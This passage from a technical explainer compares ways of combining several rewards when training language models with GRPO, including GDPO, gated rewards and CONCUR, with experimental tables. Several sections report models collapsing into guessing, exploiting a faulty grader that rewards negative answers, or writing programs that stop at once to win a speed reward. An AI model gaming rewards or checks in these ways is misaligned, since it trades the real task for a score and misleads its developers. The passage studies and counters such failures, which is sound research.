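| 0.9 | 1.1 | Just above 1 | Just above 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 4.8 | More than 1000 |
| 0.2 | 5 | More than 1000 | More than 1000 |

At a success rate of 0.2 and weights of 1000 and 1, working earns, on average, 200 times as much reward as guessing, but GRPO still converges to guessing. Although this result comes from a numerical model with three possible actions, not from a trained language model, it shows that a 1000-to-1 gap can fail even when the expected rewards strongly favour the main objective.

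In the column without division by the standard deviation, ρ × w₁ must exceed w₂. Developers can use this version, known as Dr. GRPO, but a group containing a reward of 1000 then produces an update about 1000 times as large as a group that differs only in brevity. Liu, Dong and colleagues also found that Dr. GRPO can fail at ordinary weights. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, it never learned the required output format with Dr. GRPO, while the model trained with GRPO produced the right format in 76% of cases.

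### Standardising each reward separately

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead propose standardising each reward within the group before adding them. They point out that GRPO discards useful information. With two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO gives a response a score of 0.71 whether it earns one more reward than the other response or two more. GDPO gives it 0.71 in the first case and 1.41 in the second.

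The developer must apply the weights after standardising each reward. If they multiply the correctness reward by 1000 before standardising it, its mean and standard deviation also increase by a factor of 1000, and the weight cancels. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) describes this happening with lists of medical criteria, where essential items had a weight of 1 and optional items had a weight of 0.3. After standardisation, all the items counted equally.

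In Montero and colleagues' experiment, a GDPO-trained model's final score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, was 0.026 when the weights came before standardisation and 0.213 when they came after. But the same change lowered the final score of their own method from 0.204 to 0.078. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the experiment doesn't show which position gives better answers. The algebra alone shows that the weights cancel.

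Liu and colleagues apply the weights after standardisation, so the weights keep their effect. In the earlier example of the model that mostly guesses, the one response that works through the problem gains 2.47w₁ for correctness if it succeeds. If it fails, it gains 0, because every response in the group then has the same correctness score. It loses 2.47w₂ for brevity either way. Its average score is therefore 2.47 × (ρ × w₁ − w₂), and the simple rule applies again. With a weight of 1000 on correctness, the threshold for ρ falls from one half to 0.001. GDPO then standardises the scores again across the whole batch of prompts, but this divides every score by the same number, so the ratio between the two weights doesn't change.

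### Distorted multipliers

Standardisation also affects constrained training, in which the algorithm adjusts a Lagrange multiplier until the system meets a limit. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) calculate what happens if the algorithm adds the reward and the weighted costs first and standardises the total. A multiplier of λ on a cost then acts like a multiplier of

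λ × (standard deviation of the cost) ÷ (standard deviation of the total)

on the standardised cost. The denominator depends on every reward and every multiplier, so changing one multiplier changes the influence of all the others.

Suppose the main reward and one cost are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1 within a group. With a multiplier of 1 on the cost, each has an effective weight of 0.71. A multiplier of 10 raises the cost's effective weight to 0.995 and lowers the main reward's to 0.1. A multiplier of 1000 raises the cost's only slightly further, to about 1, but lowers the main reward's to 0.001. If no response in a group breaks the limit, or all of them do, the cost has a standard deviation of zero, so the multiplier has no effect and the main reward has an effective weight of 1.

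Girgis and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan driving routes. They required it to stay on the drivable part of the road, avoid causing collisions and drive in the right direction, each at least 99% of the time. When they standardised the total, the multiplier for staying on the road rose almost to its maximum and the weight on the main reward fell almost to zero. The car still missed the 99% target, and its progress along the route kept increasing for much of the training.

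With each quantity standardised separately and the multipliers applied afterwards, the car got better at staying on the road within about 1000 training steps. In the final test on real scenes, it stayed on the road 92.8% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the other version, but it made less progress along the route. The 92.8% is still well short of 99%.

In a smaller test, Girgis and colleagues had an agent cross a grid to reach a goal and varied the weight on stepping in lava from 0.01 to 1. When they standardised the total, even a weight of 0.01 almost eliminated lava steps, so raising it further made little difference. When they standardised each term separately, lava steps fell gradually as the weight rose.

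### Weights tested on language models

Liu and colleagues tested weights on DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. They rewarded it for correct answers to maths problems and for responses of at most 4000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Before training, 85.6% of its responses to problems from AIME, a US maths competition, were too long. Training cut this to 2.1% with GRPO and 0.2% with GDPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter version trained on the same two rewards learned to keep within the limit in about 100 training steps, while its accuracy dropped and took longer to recover.

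They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. Lowering it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. A developer who halved the length weight to give accuracy more priority would have seen almost no effect.

Li and colleagues found more severe failures when they trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on maths problems with a reward for correct answers and one extra reward. In one setting, the extra reward was for responses shorter than 200 tokens. In the other, it was for negative final answers, to imitate a faulty grader, although only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The table shows the share of new problems that each model solved in at least one of four attempts. The minimum rule and the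 gate are alternatives to weights.

| Model and extra reward | Correctness reward alone | Equal weights | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Minimum rule | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, short response | 48.1% | 13.8% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 45.3% |
| 1.7B, negative answer | 48.1% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 38.7% | 49.4% |
| 4B, short response | 63.4% | 22.0% | 21.3% | 21.9% | 58.1% |
| 4B, negative answer | 63.4% | 4.1% | 61.6% | 5.1% | 63.2% |

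With equal weights and a reward for brevity, both models ended up writing about nine tokens, enough to state a guess. With a reward for negative answers instead, they answered negatively almost every time. A weight of 0.9 on correctness prevented these collapses in only one of the four cases. For Qwen3-1.7B with the negative-answer reward, Li and colleagues tried several weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the extra reward. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but it happened at every weight they tried.

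The success rate alone doesn't explain this result. At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the main reward has the higher expected value if a problem's success rate is above 11%. Training on correctness alone produced a model that answered about 31% of problems correctly, which would earn roughly 0.9 × 0.31 = 0.28 points per response. The collapsed model answered 2 or 3% correctly and received the extra reward nearly every time, so it earned about 0.12. That is less than half of what the model trained on correctness alone would earn. Training can produce this outcome when standardisation removes the weight from groups without a correct answer.

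A collapse can also be hard to reverse. Li and colleagues used a multiplier that raised the weight on the extra reward until at least half of responses earned that reward, then lowered the weight again. The weight fell to zero within about twenty steps of passing that target, so training continued on correctness alone. The models still solved just 3.5% to 22.2% of problems at the end, because they seldom gave a correct answer by then and the correctness reward had little to reinforce. Unlike the constraints on injuries and collisions discussed earlier, this multiplier enforced a minimum for the less important reward.

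The highest ratio between weights was 4 to 1 in Liu and colleagues' test and 9 to 1 in Li and colleagues', both far below 1000 to 1. Girgis and colleagues used a ratio of 16 to 1 in their driving experiment, with a weight of 0.8 on staying on the road and 0.05 on the combined score for progress and comfort. Before this training, the car stayed on the road in 78.9% of scenes. That share fell to 64.3% when they standardised the total reward, and to 76.5% when they standardised each component separately.

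These experiments don't directly show what a ratio of 1000 to 1 would do to a language model. The group scores calculated earlier suggest that under GRPO it would do little more than a ratio of 9 to 1, because the extra weight matters only in groups that already contain a correct answer. If the developer standardises each reward separately before applying the weights, a wide gap could have a much larger effect. But the lower objective would then have about a thousandth of the influence on each update, so the model might hardly learn it.

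### Paying the lower reward only after the higher one

A gate avoids these problems by giving the less important reward only if the response has received the more important one. Liu and colleagues replaced their length reward with one given only to responses that were both short enough and correct, so a short wrong answer then received nothing.

| AIME results for DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | Responses over the length limit |
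|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate raised accuracy with both algorithms, but many more responses were too long. The benefits were smaller on easier tests, and accuracy on one set of maths problems fell from 94.1% to 93.2% with GRPO. The gate also made the weights more useful. The share of overlong responses rose steadily as Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the gated length reward from 1 to 0.25.

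Li and colleagues call their version trust-anchored gating. With one main reward and one extra reward, each either 0 or 1, the formula is

reward = main × (1 + b × extra) ÷ (1 + b)

where b sets the size of the bonus. In their experiments b was 1, so a wrong answer earned 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1.

They prove that in their three-action model, GRPO converges to working on the problem from any starting point, for every positive b and every success rate above zero, unless every response earns both rewards. The main reason is that a wrong guess has the lowest possible reward, so its score is never positive. In the earlier group of seven wrong guesses and one response that works through the problem, that response scores 2.47 if it succeeds. If it fails, all eight rewards are 0 and so are the scores. Its average score is therefore 2.47ρ, which is positive even at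 a very low success rate. With ordinary weights and GRPO, its average score was positive only if ρ was above one half.

The theorem covers average updates with two yes-or-no rewards, and convergence can be very slow. In one calculation, with a success rate of 0.1 and both rewards usually earned together, convergence took 1.2 million updates. In actual training, however, the gate worked well. With the brevity reward, responses were 33% shorter for Qwen3-1.7B and 44% shorter for Qwen3-4B than after training on correctness alone, but the share of problems solved fell by 3 to 5 percentage points. With the negative-answer reward, that share barely fell, because the fault in the grader could not increase the reward for a wrong answer.

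The results were similar for programming. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B one reward for programs that passed all tests and another for programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, a limit no correct program could meet. With equal weights, the model learned to write programs that stopped immediately and solved 10.8% of problems. With the gate, it solved 58.5%, compared with 59.3% after training on correctness alone.

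Developers usually know which reward matters most, but Li and colleagues also propose a test for when they don't. They briefly train a separate copy of the model on each reward and choose the reward that changes the model's responses least, on the theory that exploiting a loophole requires unusual behaviour. Correctness changed the responses least in every setting they tried. However, a harmful reward could also change the responses very little, so developers using this test could choose it by mistake.

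### Gates and strict priority

A gate that counts secondary criteria only if a response meets every primary one can change the ranking. Suppose there are five primary and four secondary criteria, each worth one point. Without the gate, a response that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones earns 7 points, while one that meets all the primary criteria and no secondary ones earns only 5. With the gate, they earn 3 and 5 points, so the response that meets every primary criterion correctly ranks first.

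But the gate also removes differences that strict priority would count. Two responses that both meet three primary criteria earn 3 points each, even if one meets every secondary criterion and the other meets none. With a gate on injuries, the delivery robot would have no reason to protect parcels on a run where it had already injured someone. This is often acceptable in training, where the aim is runs without injuries, but it could matter for a robot that has to keep working after an accident.

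Gating in both directions fails. The minimum rule gives the smaller of the two rewards, so a response must be both correct and short to get any reward. This removes the reward for wrong short guesses, but also for correct long answers. Both models in Li and colleagues' experiments learned to guess when only short, correct responses were rewarded. With the negative-answer reward, Qwen3-1.7B could get a reward only on the 5% of problems with a negative answer. It solved 38.7% of problems, about 9 percentage points fewer than with the correctness reward alone.

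Montero and colleagues use a softer version that gives more weight to whichever standardised reward is lowest for a response. It did better than GDPO on HealthBench at all three model sizes tested. But the lowest reward may belong to the least important objective, or to one that a judge scores inaccurately. When they reversed half of the scores for one criterion, a strict minimum gave that criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, and the softer version gave it 1.2 times.

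A gate can also leave the model with nothing to learn from. In the driving test, Girgis and colleagues tried a reward that multiplied the score for progress and comfort by four safety terms, so any violation reduced the total to zero. The car's overall score in real scenes fell from 0.651 before this training to 0.612 afterwards, whereas multipliers with separate standardisation raised it to 0.774. They attribute the poor result to the information lost whenever a route breaks any rule. If every route in a group breaks one, they all earn zero, and the reward doesn't distinguish minor violations from severe ones. Li and colleagues' gate has the same limitation on problems that the model never solves.

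### When every response passes the gate

A gate stops a wrong answer from earning the lower-tier reward, but it doesn't control how much that reward matters among correct answers. If all eight responses are correct and one is slightly too long, standardisation gives that response a score of −2.47, however small the difference in reward. Li and colleagues' bonus b also cancels in such a group, so a bonus of 0.01 has the same effect as a bonus of 1.

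Leng and colleagues compare this with a group that has four correct, short answers and four wrong ones. Under GDPO with equal weights and a gated length reward, each wrong answer has a total score of −1.87. A correct answer can therefore receive a larger penalty for a trivial difference in length than a wrong answer receives for being wrong.

They encountered this problem when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a mixture of maths, programming, instruction following and writing. Every task had a gated reward for length, and writing also had a gated quality score from another model. Late in training, all eight answers were correct in 16% of the maths groups used for updates. Removing the gated rewards raised the maths score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3.

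Their method, CONCUR, keeps the gated rewards but changes their standardised scores as little as possible to satisfy two conditions. A response with a higher main reward can't have a lower score on a gated reward, and all responses with the highest possible main reward must have the same score on that gated reward.

Suppose three essays have quality scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The 0.7 essay is twice the desired length, so it earns no length reward, while the other two each earn a length reward of 1.

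| Essay | Quality, standardised | Length, standardised | Total with GDPO | Length after CONCUR | Total with CONCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 0.5, right length | −1 | 0.58 | −0.42 | −0.29 | −1.29 |
| Quality 0.7, too long | 0 | −1.15 | −1.15 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Quality 0.9, right length | 1 | 0.58 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 1.58 |

GDPO ranks the middle essay below the worst one because of its length. CONCUR detects no conflict for the best essay and leaves its length score alone, but replaces the other two essays' length scores with their average, so the totals follow the order of quality. Leng and colleagues prove that, within a group, CONCUR's totals always follow the main reward's order when that reward gates all the others and the weights are positive.

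They tested the default version on three models and 15 benchmarks. The table compares it with GDPO using the same gated rewards and weights.

| Model | Average, GDPO | Average, CONCUR | Maths, GDPO | Maths, CONCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 54.3 | 58.7 | 41.3 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.4 | 64.0 | 46.6 | 56.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 53.9 | 59.1 | 50.2 | 56.5 |

Halving the weights on the gated rewards raised the maths score much less than removing those rewards did, and gave a lower average than CONCUR on all three models. Even with a smaller weight, length still determines the order of the answers whenever they are all correct.

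CONCUR's maths gains came mainly from the condition that treats all fully correct answers alike. When every answer in a group is correct, this condition removes the incentive for shorter answers, and the length reward for correct maths answers fell during training. A developer who wants correct answers to be as short as possible would do better with Li and colleagues' gate, which keeps that incentive. On OLMo-3-7B, removing the gated rewards gave higher maths and programming scores than CONCUR, but a lower average across all tasks.

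CONCUR also applies its rule however small the difference in quality is. If a judge scores two essays 0.70 and 0.71 for quality, the second can't get a lower length score than the first, even if it is twice as long and the difference in quality is within the judge's error. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is wrong for designers who would let a lower-priority objective outweigh a small difference in the main one. Such a designer could round the quality scores first, so that nearly equal essays tie and length can decide between them.
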